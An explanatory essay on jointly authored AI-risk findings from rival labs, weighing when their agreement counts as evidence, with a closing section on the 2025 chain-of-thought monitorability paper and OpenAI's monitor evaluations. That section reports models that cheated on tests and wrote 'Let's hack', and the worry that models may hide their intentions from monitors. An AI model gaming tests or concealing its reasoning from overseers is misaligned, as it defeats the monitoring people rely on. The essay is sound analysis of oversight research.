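# Jointly authored risk findings from rival AI labs: what they signal and how they fail

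## What is a jointly authored risk finding, and which ones exist?

Companies that compete to build the most capable AI systems sometimes jointly publish claims about the dangers of those systems. On 28 September 2026, for example, 22 researchers released *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI; Jack Clark, a co-founder of its rival Anthropic; Eric Horvitz of Microsoft; and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The researchers concluded, from evidence they called preliminary, that AI that does AI research could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which years of progress happen in months or less. They also warned that people could lose control of the resulting systems.

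OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers and researchers. When people from both sign the same warning, readers tend to take it more seriously than a warning from either company alone. Whether they should depends a lot on what kind of document it is and who endorses it.

A joint finding is a published claim about AI risk that people or bodies from two or more competing labs are accountable for. The labs are mostly frontier labs (companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current ability), such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

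A few other terms recur in these documents. A reasoning model is trained to work through a problem in writing, called its chain of thought, before it answers. A safety evaluation tests what a model can do, or tends to do, in situations that might bring out harmful behaviour. One simple kind checks whether a model will reveal a password that its instructions tell it to protect. OpenAI (2025) cautions that such tests are difficult by design, so a failure rate in a test is not a failure rate in ordinary use. When a lab releases a model, it usually also publishes a system card, which reports the tests it ran and the abilities and risks it found. The lab writes the card about its own product, and no competitor shares responsibility for it.

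### Five forms

The September 2026 document is a joint paper, and each named author is personally responsible for it. Any author can resist a sentence by threatening to withdraw, and an employer that reviews its staff's papers can keep an employee from signing. Joint papers may contain new data, but this one mostly reviews other people's measurements, including the one behind its most striking number.

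Chan and colleagues used Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r, the returns to research effort. If AI systems do all AI research and r is above 1, each software improvement adds enough automated labour to make the next one come sooner, whereas progress slows if r is below 1. The central estimates for three subfields range from 1.2 to 1.9. Using their averages, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as today. The estimates are very uncertain, and the 90% interval extends below 1 for two of the three subfields.

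Anyone could have done that calculation from the published figures. The companies hold the data that would make it more precise, such as how they divide research spending between staff and computing power, and Chan and colleagues urge governments to consider making companies report them. Pachocki and Clark hold senior posts at two of those companies, but the paper doesn't include their employers' unpublished numbers.

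In a reciprocal evaluation, by contrast, each lab runs its own safety tests on the other's models and publishes the results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2025. The purpose is to produce new data, and the labs don't need to agree on wording because each writes and answers for its own report. The tested company can still influence the evaluation by controlling access to its models. OpenAI notes that both labs relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, though either could have declined to do so.

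Forum briefs come from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. Its *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs up to the end of July 2026, including one on chain-of-thought monitorability dated 27 January 2026. The Forum takes responsibility for the briefs on its members' behalf. Its members fund it, so each presumably has something close to a veto over what it publishes. Judging by their titles, most of the briefs cover taxonomies, thresholds or "emerging practices", and few report experiments.

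A joint statement is a short text, signed by employees or leaders of several labs, that offers no new evidence. The largest so far, *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The drafters of a joint statement choose its wording with potential signatories in mind, and once it is public, people can only sign it as written or decline. IFP, a think tank, finds three separate claims in the July text: that labs are close to fully automating their research, that this would pose serious risks, and that building the option to pace is a good response. A signature covers all three, regardless of how sure the signer is of each. No one can hold every signatory to account, because some signed anonymously. A first-day copy of the list, captured by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026),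 had 867 named and 267 anonymous entries.

The fifth form, a report that an outsider assembles from several labs' evidence, fits the definition only loosely. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, published one in May 2026, and Chan and colleagues quote it on what OpenAI and Google reported about their own use of AI. The outsider is responsible for the conclusions, and each lab for the evidence it supplies. A lab can withhold evidence, and the terms on which it gave access determine whether it can also block a sentence in the report. Such a report can reveal data that no lab had published.

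### What a byline commits an employer to

A jointly authored risk finding has very little formal standing. In July 2025, 41 authors published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a paper on catching misbehaviour by reading a model's chain of thought. Eleven of them worked at Google DeepMind, six at OpenAI, five at Anthropic, and one each at Meta and Amazon. According to a note on the first page, the paper gives the authors' own views and not necessarily those of their institutions. It also lists four "expert endorsers", one of them from Anthropic, who back the paper without being authors.

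The *Pacing the Frontier* website has similar wording above the personal comments. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI alignment and safety at Google DeepMind and is a senior author of the chain-of-thought paper, began an interview with 80,000 Hours by stressing that the opinions were his alone.

Without these disclaimers, a researcher would probably need the company to adopt every sentence before signing, and few such papers would appear. But the disclaimers also mean that the recommendations bind nobody. Korbak and colleagues advise developers to weigh monitorability when they decide how to train and deploy models. Pachocki is also an author of that paper, but OpenAI did not commit to following its advice by letting him sign it.

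A signer's seniority can blur the line between a personal and a company statement. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, and it is hard to treat a chief executive's signature as purely personal. Even so, Anthropic and OpenAI both later endorsed the statement as companies, which would have been unnecessary if the signatures had already represented their positions. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reproduces both endorsements in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Anthropic supported the statement outright and pointed to its own research. OpenAI wrote that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future", and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government.

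The signatures don't represent the views of each lab's whole staff either. Mowshowitz also quotes a rough count, based on LinkedIn workforce figures, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed, compared with 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's.

The affiliation printed beside a name can mislead. Dawn Song signed the July 2026 statement as a vice president of AI research at Meta. Two months later, the intelligence-explosion paper listed her affiliation as the University of California, Berkeley, so a reader counting labs from that byline would not count Meta.

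Sharing a byline with lab executives also does not commit the other authors to supporting the labs. Alan Chan, the lead author of the intelligence-explosion paper, works at the think tank GovAI. The day after the paper appeared, he told reporters in Washington, "We can't trust them completely to tell us about the safety of models." Gioino (2026) reported in *We can't trust them completely* that Chan said labs had run models internally without their safeguards, and that published evaluations may not have reflected how the labs used the models. The chain-of-thought paper also has first authors from outside the labs, one at the UK AI Security Institute and one at the testing organisation Apollo Research.

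### Publication review

An employer may have reviewed a paper before publication even if it says the paper's views are not its own. Most of what outsiders know about this review comes from people who have been through it.

Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher, left Google DeepMind in March 2025 after seven years. In *Career Update* (Carlini, 2025), he writes that getting papers approved had become "considerably more difficult" and that he had managed to publish only by pushing ahead regardless of the rules. He wanted scientific papers free of "the linguistic hedging of a legal brief". He kept the details of his complaints private.

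A month later the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced a tougher internal review, with a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. The newspaper's sources for the tougher review were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). Researchers also told the newspaper that DeepMind had held back work in which Google's own models did badly. It had also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to the summary in Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. If that is right, a lab may keep quiet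 about a rival's flaws as well as its own.

Other labs have had similar disputes. *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir* (Huang and Weinberg) reports that Meta added a further review for its fundamental research group, which annoyed some members. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" at the company on people trying to publish research about the risks of AGI, AI with broadly human-level ability. The following year he co-authored the chain-of-thought paper with six people who still worked there.

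The economist Tom Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which draws on reporting by WIRED. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that OpenAI had grown wary of publishing on AI's economic harms. OpenAI replied that it had only widened the economic research team's scope, according to the extract in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*.

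Most of these witnesses had left their labs or would not give their names, and they were talking about economics, security or commercially useful methods. None described a lab removing a sentence from a joint paper. Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic, believed that it treats safety work as research to publish, though he admitted that he had received special treatment. Still, if several labs filter what their staff publish, a published joint paper shows that each employer allowed it, but we can't tell from it how many others an employer blocked.

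### The joint publications of 2016 to 2023

Researchers at different labs were writing about risk together before there was much to compete over. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) had six authors from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, including Dario Amodei and Chris Olah. It contained no experiments, but divided the ways an AI system might cause accidents into five research problems. Its running example was a cleaning robot that might knock over a vase because its goal doesn't mention vases, or learn to cover up a mess instead of cleaning it.

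A year later OpenAI and DeepMind ran experiments together. In "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017), Paul Christiano of OpenAI, Jan Leike of DeepMind and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of a software agent and asked which they preferred. They trained a second model to predict the answers, then trained the agent to score well with that model. Labs later used this basic method to train chatbots. The paper presents a safety technique more than a finding about risk, but the two labs produced its data jointly. In the 2025 exercise, by contrast, OpenAI tested Anthropic's models through Anthropic's public API.

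Two publications from May 2023 are closer to today's joint findings. In "Model evaluation for extreme risks", Toby Shevlane of DeepMind and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, argued that developers should test models for dangerous abilities and for any tendency to use them. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center wanted to show people who took AI's most severe risks seriously how many others did too. John Schulman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, gave much the same reason for signing *Pacing the Frontier* three years later.

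The careers of those early authors show how the rivalry grew. In 2016 Amodei and Olah worked at Google and Schulman at OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than a year old. All three signed the July 2026 statement, Amodei and Olah as co-founders of Anthropic and Schulman as chief scientist of Thinking Machines. Leike was at DeepMind in 2017 and at Anthropic when he signed.

By then the labs were competing for one another's staff with pay comparable to that of professional athletes. Of the researchers and engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki Data figures reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog group called the Midas Project, told Nolan that the agreement in the July statement struck him as a warning to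 heed because of the industry's "many bitter rivalries". The companies compete more fiercely than they did in 2016, but many of their signatories used to be colleagues.

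## When is agreement between rivals evidence?

Agreement between two labs supports a claim only if the labs would have been less likely to agree had the claim been false. Statisticians measure this with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives a claim about AI risk a 20% chance of being true before hearing from any lab. The reader also thinks a lab endorses 80% of true claims of this kind and 20% of false ones. One endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.8/0.2, or 4.

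Say 200 of 1,000 such claims are true and 800 are false. The lab endorses 160 of the true ones and 160 of the false ones, so a claim it endorses has a 50% chance of being true. If a second, equally accurate lab judges the same claims independently, both labs will endorse 128 of the true claims and 32 of the false ones, so a claim endorsed by both has an 80% chance of being true. But if the second lab just copies the first, the chance stays at 50%.

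Labs can also share a motive even when they judge independently. Suppose both labs would gain if people believed the claim, and this raises the rate at which they endorse false claims to 60%. They now both endorse 128 true claims and 288 false ones, so two endorsements raise the chance that a claim is true to only about 31%. A single endorsement from a lab without the motive raised the chance more. Five labs with the motive would have to endorse a claim to bring the chance just past 50%.

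These rates are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But economists have studied what makes an interested party's claims believable and when it helps to ask a second party.

### Costly signals and cheap talk

All job applicants have a reason to call themselves able, so employers learn little from the claim. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, showed how education could separate the able from the rest even if it taught nothing employers valued. In his example, some workers produce 1 unit and others 2. Reaching education level y costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones half as much. An employer pays 2 to anyone who reaches a set level and 1 to everyone else. If that level is 1.5, the less productive workers would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so only the more productive workers, who spend 0.75 for the same gain, reach it. The employer can then tell the groups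 apart, as with any level between 1 and 2.

A signal is credible when sending it is less of a sacrifice for those who have the quality it is meant to show. Expense alone isn't enough, because a safety conference costs a lab the same amount whether or not it believes its own warnings. Delaying a model's release is a better signal, because a lab that thinks the model is dangerous gives up less by waiting, since an early release might lead to an accident and lawsuits. But a lab with a disappointing model also loses little by waiting, so outsiders could mistake a commercial delay for caution.

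Spence assumed that applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. Labs publish often, so they have reputations to protect, which can make a message credible even when it is easy to send. Reputation works best for claims that readers can soon check. If a lab warns that people may lose control of AI some years from now, it could take a long time to show that the warning was wrong.

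A company gives up very little by signing a statement. Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender gives up nothing by sending it and the recipient can't check it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows the truth and a receiver who acts on the sender's message, when the two want somewhat different things. In equilibrium, when neither can do better by changing only their own behaviour, the sender reports only a range in which the truth lies. If the two settle on the most informative equilibrium, the receiver does better the closer their preferences are.

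A small example shows why precision breaks down. Suppose the danger from AI is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A government wants precautions to match the danger, while a lab wants them 0.1 higher. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance from what it wants. If the government believed exact figures, the lab would add 0.1 to each one, and the government would learn to subtract it. But the lab can still credibly report that the danger is "low" (below 0.3) or "high" (above 0.3). The government responds with precautions of 0.15 or 0.65, the midpoints of those ranges. When the danger is 0.3, the lab would like precautions of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it has no reason to shift the boundary. If the lab wanted precautions 0.25 or more above the danger, it could convey nothing.

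Vague wording in a joint statement may be the most that an interested party can credibly say without evidence, so it is not always a sign of timidity.

Labs can also publish evidence that others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* divides most of this theory into work on cheap talk and work on senders who can withhold information but cannot lie. Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied the second case in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*. They found that a decision maker may not need competing sources if she knows what information exists and what the interested party wants. She can assume that anything missing is bad for the party that left it out, which gives that party a reason to disclose all but the worst results. If she lacks this knowledge, competition between sources is generally not enough, although it can be if their interests are sufficiently opposed.

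Readers of AI research usually don't know which tests a lab ran, so they can't tell whether a lab that published nothing got a bad result or never ran the test. Suppose half of all labs run a certain test, one in five of those gets a bad result, and labs publish only good results. Then only one in six of the labs that publish nothing is hiding a bad result, and a reader who assumed they all were would usually be wrong.

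### Adding a second expert

*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) adds a second expert to the cheap-talk model. Both experts know the truth about a single quantity, and the decision maker hears them one after the other. If both are biased in the same direction, she never gains by consulting both, because the second expert knows nothing the first doesn't and has little reason to correct an exaggeration that serves them both. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and a longer debate with rebuttals may reveal the whole truth.

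Rival labs can have opposed or common interests, depending on the claim. They have opposed interests on whose model is safer, so it would be strong evidence if OpenAI conceded that an Anthropic model resisted misuse better than its own. They have a common interest in customers and investors believing that AI is very powerful. They may also both favour rules that large companies can afford to follow more easily than start-ups can. For claims that serve a common interest, Krishna and Morgan's result suggests that a second lab's agreement adds little if the lab offers no evidence of its own.

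A second endorsement from a lab with the same bias as its rival may still add a little if that lab has looked at different evidence. In the two-expert model, both experts know exactly the same facts, but labs have different AI models and different internal data. In the example with the shared motive, one endorsement moved the reader from 20% to 25%, and a second independent one to 31%.

Most arguments about AI also involve more than one quantity. Battaglini (2002) showed in *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* that with two or more dimensions, two experts can typically reveal everything, however far their interests are from the decision maker's. In the paper's 1999 version, he assumed that both experts observe the truth and report at the same time, and that no state is ruled out in advance. The experts' biases must also point in different directions that are not exact opposites.

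Battaglini's example is the 1977 debate in the US House of Representatives over the Clean Air Act. Supporters of tighter rules talked about health and the environment and almost ignored the economy. Their opponents argued almost entirely about the economy, especially car industry jobs. Both sides were strongly biased, but the House learned a good deal about each subject.

In the AI case, the two quantities are the risks from an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model. If each company cared only about how its own model looked, a reader could ask each one about the other's model and believe both answers. But each company also gains when its rival's model looks bad. If each wants its own model to look safer and its rival's to look more dangerous by the same amount, their biases are exact opposites and Battaglini's condition fails. A reader would then need tests that others can repeat.

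Real people may be more honest than the models imply. *Nothing But the Truth* (Boudreau and McCubbins, 2008) reports laboratory experiments in which competition between experts produced more truthful statements than game theorists would predict.

A second source can also change how much the first one discloses. In the model in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026), each sender has separate evidence, which it can hide but not falsify. If neither disclosing nor hiding has a downside for the sender, it behaves just as it would alone. When disclosure does have a downside, such as letting competitors learn from it, the presence of others makes each sender disclose less. A sender for whom disclosure is barely worthwhile expects the others' reports to bring the audience closer to the truth anyway, so it withholds its evidence. An extra sender can then leave the audience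 worse off, even if the senders have opposite interests.

The effect reverses when hiding evidence carries a large penalty. A sender that stays silent hopes the audience will think better of it than the facts justify, but it gains less from silence if it expects other reports to correct that impression. Kartik and colleagues give the example of Honda, which US regulators fined $70 million in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. For AI labs, this suggests that rivals' openness does more good where whistleblowers or regulators are likely to catch a lab that hides a bad result.

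### One message instead of two

In all of these models the senders report separately, whereas co-authors talk first and then send one message. Two separate reports can agree or conflict, and a reader learns from either. Readers of a joint paper see only the wording that the co-authors agreed on, after any changes made because one of them threatened to withdraw.

Catonini, Kurbatov and Stepanov (2019), in *Independent versus Collective Expertise*, compared experts who report independently with experts who share their evidence first. The experts want to look competent and cannot prove what they have seen, and everyone eventually learns the truth. An expert whose evidence goes against the accepted view may therefore keep quiet. Suppose two experts begin 75% sure that a risk is minor, and each one's evidence is right 70% of the time. An expert who sees signs of a serious risk should still think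 it only 44% likely, and calling the risk minor is safer for the expert's reputation. If the two share their evidence and find that both saw such signs, the probability rises to 64%, and they can report a serious risk together.

This is a good argument for joint papers, since researchers at two labs might each have seen something worrying and written it off as a quirk of their own models. But experts who report jointly tend to conceal their disagreements. In the informative equilibrium that works for the widest range of starting beliefs, the report reveals when both experts have evidence against the accepted view, but readers can't distinguish a split from shared support for that view. Catonini and colleagues conclude that separate reports are better when a question is wide open and joint reports are better when opinion leans strongly one way, unless it leans so strongly that even two contrary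 signals could not overturn it. Joint reports also become more informative as the number of experts grows, which favours papers like the 2025 one on chain-of-thought monitoring, with its 41 authors.

These experts care only about their reputations, but labs also care what governments do with the information. *Eliciting information from a committee* (Zapechelnyuk, 2013) studies a committee whose members collude over what to disclose. Under fairly general conditions, a decision maker can learn everything they know only if the result of full disclosure is Pareto undominated for the members, meaning that no other outcome would make one of them better off without making another worse off. If the question is which of two models is safer, any distortion that helps one lab hurts the other, so they have no reason to collude. If the question is whether the whole industry needs expensive regulation,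 all the labs might gain by leaving out the same information.

Rivals can also reveal information when they cooperate that they would withhold when they compete. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) describes two drug companies whose drugs each work well for 20% of patients. Each company decides whether to let every patient learn if its drug would work for them. Half the patients always buy the drug that looks better, and the others buy only if a drug is more likely than not to work well for them. If neither company reveals anything, each sells to 25% of patients. If both do, each sells to 34%. But a company that reveals alone sells to only 20%, while its competitor sells to 40%, so both stay silent. If they could coordinate, they would both reveal.

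Whether a joint venture tells consumers more or less depends on what each company can test. If each could publish results about the other's drug, both would, and the truth would come out without cooperation. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this for senders who choose their tests simultaneously, pay nothing for them and cannot hide the results. When each company can run trials on both drugs, a joint venture can only reduce what consumers learn, but it will sometimes tell them more when each company can test only its own.

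AI labs are in both situations. A lab with access to a rival's released models can test them and report flaws without the rival's cooperation. But only the lab itself has records of its internal models, training methods and use of AI in research. No lab wants to be the only one to publish these records, so joint disclosure could add the most here, though the intelligence-explosion paper includes none.

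A joint paper also doesn't show who declined to join it. In the example at the start of this section, two independent endorsements raised the chance that a claim was true to 80%. Suppose the organisers had asked five labs, and the other three had assessed the claim and refused to endorse it. With the same rates, each refusal cancels one endorsement, and the chance falls to 6%. Real refusals are weaker evidence against a claim, because a lab may decline on legal advice or for lack of time. Still, a list of signatories is hard to interpret unless readers know which labs were asked.

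### Statements against interest

People tend to believe statements that hurt the speaker's own position, and US law reflects this. Courts normally exclude hearsay, but the Federal Rules of Evidence make an exception for some statements by unavailable witnesses. The statement must be so contrary to the speaker's interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court limited the exception to the parts of a confession that incriminate the speaker. People who confess often also shift some of the blame to others, and admitting their own guilt doesn't make those claims more reliable.

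The same caution makes sense for a paper about AI risk. If a lab's researchers admit that a safeguard failed and then recommend rules that suit their employer, only the admission deserves the extra trust.

Some claims about risk go against the interests of the lab that makes them. A lab that reports that its own model deceived users or helped with an attack could lose customers and be sued. If DeepMind did hold back unflattering results about Google's models, it was probably to avoid this kind of harm. A finding that a widely used safety method is unreliable also hurts a lab that relies on the method. Some recommendations would cost money if governments or labs followed them. The intelligence-explosion paper's proposed reporting rules would expose spending figures that labs keep private, and a lab that followed the chain-of-thought paper's advice on training might have to give up some performance.

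It is harder to say what a lab loses by warning that AI in general could be catastrophic. Critics point out that the warning also advertises how powerful the lab's products are, and that safety rules with high fixed costs would keep out smaller competitors. But the warning can also frighten customers and give politicians a reason to restrict the company, possibly in ways it can't control. Labs may gain and lose by different amounts, since a company that markets itself as careful benefits more from public concern than one that doesn't. A general warning is probably somewhat better evidence than pure advertising and much weaker evidence than an admission about a specific product.

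The harm from a statement may also fall on someone other than the person who makes it. A researcher can become well known for a result that embarrasses the company, while an executive with a large shareholding loses money. The anonymous signers of *Pacing the Frontier* risked very little. The number who chose anonymity suggests that some staff expected signing by name to hurt them, though employees whose chief executive had also signed may have faced no such risk.

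Publishing together also reduces what each lab risks by admitting a problem. A lab that admits alone that its monitoring often misses misbehaviour can lose customers to a competitor, but if five labs admit it on the same day, the customers have nowhere better to go. This makes uncomfortable facts easier to disclose, which is the benefit Gentzkow and Kamenica found for the drug companies. It also makes the admission weaker proof of sincerity than it would have been from one lab alone.

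### When labs make the same mistakes

Honest labs can make the same mistake if one relies on the other's judgement. Suppose the second lab adopts the first lab's judgement half the time and otherwise makes its own. With the rates from the beginning of this section, two endorsements then raise the chance that a claim is true to 60%, compared with 80% if the labs are fully independent. Copying half the time therefore removes two-thirds of the increase that an independent second endorsement would have provided.

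If the labs may all share a flaw, agreement among more of them can lower the reader's confidence in a claim. Suppose there is a 10% chance that every lab uses the same faulty test, which leads them all to endorse the claim whether or not it is true, and that otherwise they judge independently at the original rates. The reader's confidence peaks at about 57% when three labs agree and falls to 33% when ten do. Ten independent labs that each recognise a true claim 80% of the time would all endorse it only about one time in nine, so agreement among all ten starts to suggest that they share the faulty test.

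Frontier labs are prone to the same mistakes, partly because they use similar methods, such as training chatbots on human preferences. If this training tends to produce models that hide certain behaviour from testers, several labs could get the same falsely reassuring results.

The rivals also rely on the same measurements. The intelligence-explosion paper has 22 authors, but its calculation uses one set of estimates of research returns, from Ho and Whitfill. If those estimates are too high, the calculation is wrong no matter how many people signed it. The authors' agreement is evidence that they found the estimates reasonable, and some may have checked them against what they see at work, but they didn't make 22 separate measurements.

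Many staff have moved between these labs, taking their assumptions with them. Two labs whose safety researchers trained together may overlook the same things. These moves can also help, because a researcher who used to work at the other lab may know where its evidence is weak.

Outside evaluators can also make the labs' results less independent. Organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute study models from more than one company. If three labs cite the same evaluator's test, the three citations count as only one test, and a mistake in its design affects all three labs. The evaluator may have less of a commercial motive than the labs, so its work can still reduce the bias in what readers hear.

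It is unclear how strongly the labs' errors are correlated in practice. A reader can get some idea by tracing a joint finding back to its data and counting how many separate experiments support it. Two labs that find the same problem in different models, using tests they designed separately, provide better evidence than a dozen labs whose researchers read the same paper and agreed with it.

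## What did the 2025 chain-of-thought paper say, and did the labs act on it?

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* is a good test of whether labs follow their own researchers' advice. It made three recommendations to frontier model developers in July 2025, and those companies have since released several generations of models.

The work was led from outside the labs, by joint first authors Tomek Korbak of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Mikita Balesni of Apollo Research, a nonprofit. The three senior authors came from rival labs: Bowen Baker from OpenAI, Rohin Shah from Google DeepMind and Vlad Mikulik from Anthropic. The four endorsers were Samuel Bowman of Anthropic, Geoffrey Hinton, and John Schulman and Ilya Sutskever, both OpenAI co-founders who had moved to newer labs. Fortune (2025) described another author, Dan Hendrycks, as a safety adviser to xAI, although the byline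 lists only his post at the Center for AI Safety. Under the paper's disclaimer, its advice is the authors' own, not their employers'.

### Why a hard task leaves a written trace

Nearly all frontier models are transformers, neural networks that produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers and can't go back down. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as text and processes that text on the next pass. A transformer with 100 layers can therefore do roughly 100 steps of reasoning in a row before it has to write something.

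Korbak and colleagues concluded that a hard enough task forces a transformer to use its chain of thought as working memory. They also claimed that people can understand this text by default, because models first learn to write from human language. The first claim follows from the architecture, but the second is only an observation about current models.

A model may also write out its reasoning when it doesn't have to, which Korbak and colleagues call a propensity, rather than a necessity, to think out loud. Models that cheated in experiments often wrote about it in their chains of thought, with phrases such as "Let's hack". This is partly because developers mostly reward a reasoning model for its final answer, without rewarding or penalizing the reasoning before it, so the reasoning can contain things that training has removed from the answers.

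Monitoring that relies on models' propensity to write out their reasoning stops working if that habit changes, but if it relies on necessity, it should last as long as dangerous tasks are too hard to do without writing. Korbak and colleagues didn't know how much of monitoring's early success came from each.

"Chain of Thought Monitorability" describes four ways developers could lose the ability to monitor a model's reasoning. Heavy reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct answers, does not reward readable reasoning, so the text could drift away from ordinary language. Developers could train the text directly, for example by rewarding short or inoffensive reasoning, and it might then stop reflecting how the model reached its answer. Training that scores only the answers can also affect the reasoning, because the same network writes both. Finally, a new architecture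 could let a model reason at length in its internal numbers without writing the steps down.

A lab chooses whether to adopt a new architecture or reward tidy reasoning, but drift and indirect pressure can come from ordinary training, so a lab could lose the ability to monitor its models' reasoning without deciding to.

### What the authors asked for

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to work towards standard evaluations of monitorability, to publish the results in system cards with their methods and limitations, and to consider the scores when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For instance, if monitorability fell during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version. A developer considering an architecture without a readable chain of thought might weigh whether to proceed, then document the decision in the system card.

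The third request is very loose. Korbak and colleagues set no minimum score and accepted that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a large gain in alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). A lab would have to look at its scores to follow the advice, but it could measure a steep fall, weigh it against other evidence and still release the model.

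They did not ask for a firm promise to leave the chain of thought alone, because that would rule out training the reasoning directly, which they thought could plausibly make models substantially safer. They also made no recommendation on whether to show users the full text, because showing it might pressure companies to make it look harmless.

Korbak and colleagues warned that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is safe. Some dangerous actions may need little reasoning, and they expected models to need written reasoning for fewer tasks as they improved. They also warned that future models might learn to conceal their intentions. They therefore recommended monitoring only as an addition to other safety research.

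### Common knowledge without a commitment

Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, welcomed the paper in a comment on Korbak and colleagues' forum post. He expected companies to abandon readable reasoning by default, and hoped that "common knowledge of the dangers" would prevent or delay this. But he added that the paper "doesn't commit anyone to anything".

Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Common knowledge can change what a lab does even if the lab learns nothing new about the danger. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe a coordination problem in which all developers might be better off if everyone kept reasoning readable, but each may fear losing to a competitor that switches to something cheaper.

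Suppose two labs each choose between a readable design and an opaque one. If both stay readable, each gains 4, and if both go opaque, each gains 2. A lab that goes opaque alone gains 3 and leaves its rival with 0. A lab then does better by staying readable if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above two-thirds. A public paper signed by senior people at both labs could plausibly raise that estimate from 50% to 70%, which would be enough. But if going opaque alone is worth 5, each lab does better by going opaque whatever it expects the other to do, and common knowledge doesn't help. The labs would then need an enforceable agreement or a law to keep their designs readable. Delaney and colleagues likewise argue that the right mechanism depends on the size of the "monitorability tax", which is what a developer gives up by staying monitorable compared with the benefit to society.

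In a comment on the same post, Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, doubted that safety norms of this kind would survive commercial pressure. He recalled that many safety researchers had once preferred to reward models for good reasoning steps and not just for correct results. Labs then found that rewarding results worked better, and most of them did so. Hilton expected labs to abandon a rule against training on the chain of thought as soon as breaking it became useful. He thought Korbak and colleagues were wise not to set such a rule.

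Shah disputed the history. He remembered perhaps five to ten of Google DeepMind's thousands of employees favouring rewarding reasoning steps for safety reasons, while many at OpenAI had opposed it on safety grounds. Kokotajlo agreed that the older idea never had as much support as the 2025 paper. If they are right, Hilton's example is a weak precedent because there was no widely shared norm for labs to break, but his point about incentives doesn't depend on the example.

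The same discussion shows that an author can sign a paper without endorsing or even remembering its exact wording. A reader quoted a sentence about the chains of thought of older models, from the opening paragraph of the paper's first section. Shah didn't recognise it and said he thought he disagreed with it. Once he saw the context, he endorsed the underlying argument but wished the wording were slightly different, and he was sure the authors would disagree among themselves at that level of detail.

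### OpenAI's evaluations

OpenAI acted on the first recommendation about five months later, when it introduced 13 evaluations covering 24 environments in *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025). In each evaluation, a second AI model, the monitor, has to infer something about what the first model did.

Some of the evaluations change the first model's situation, for instance by adding a hint to a question, and test whether the monitor can detect the hint's influence on the answer. In others, the model solves a problem with only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify which solution it used. In the rest, the monitor predicts a property of the result that researchers can verify, such as whether a program cheated on its tests.

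The score is the product of two rates, which are how often the monitor detects the property when it is present and how often it correctly reports that it is absent. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, because it never correctly reports an absence.

OpenAI found most frontier reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so". In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and answers, and longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. Results were very poor on one test of whether a model was adjusting its answer to please the user. Monitorability barely changed during two of OpenAI's large reinforcement learning runs, though the company warned that much larger runs might have a different effect.

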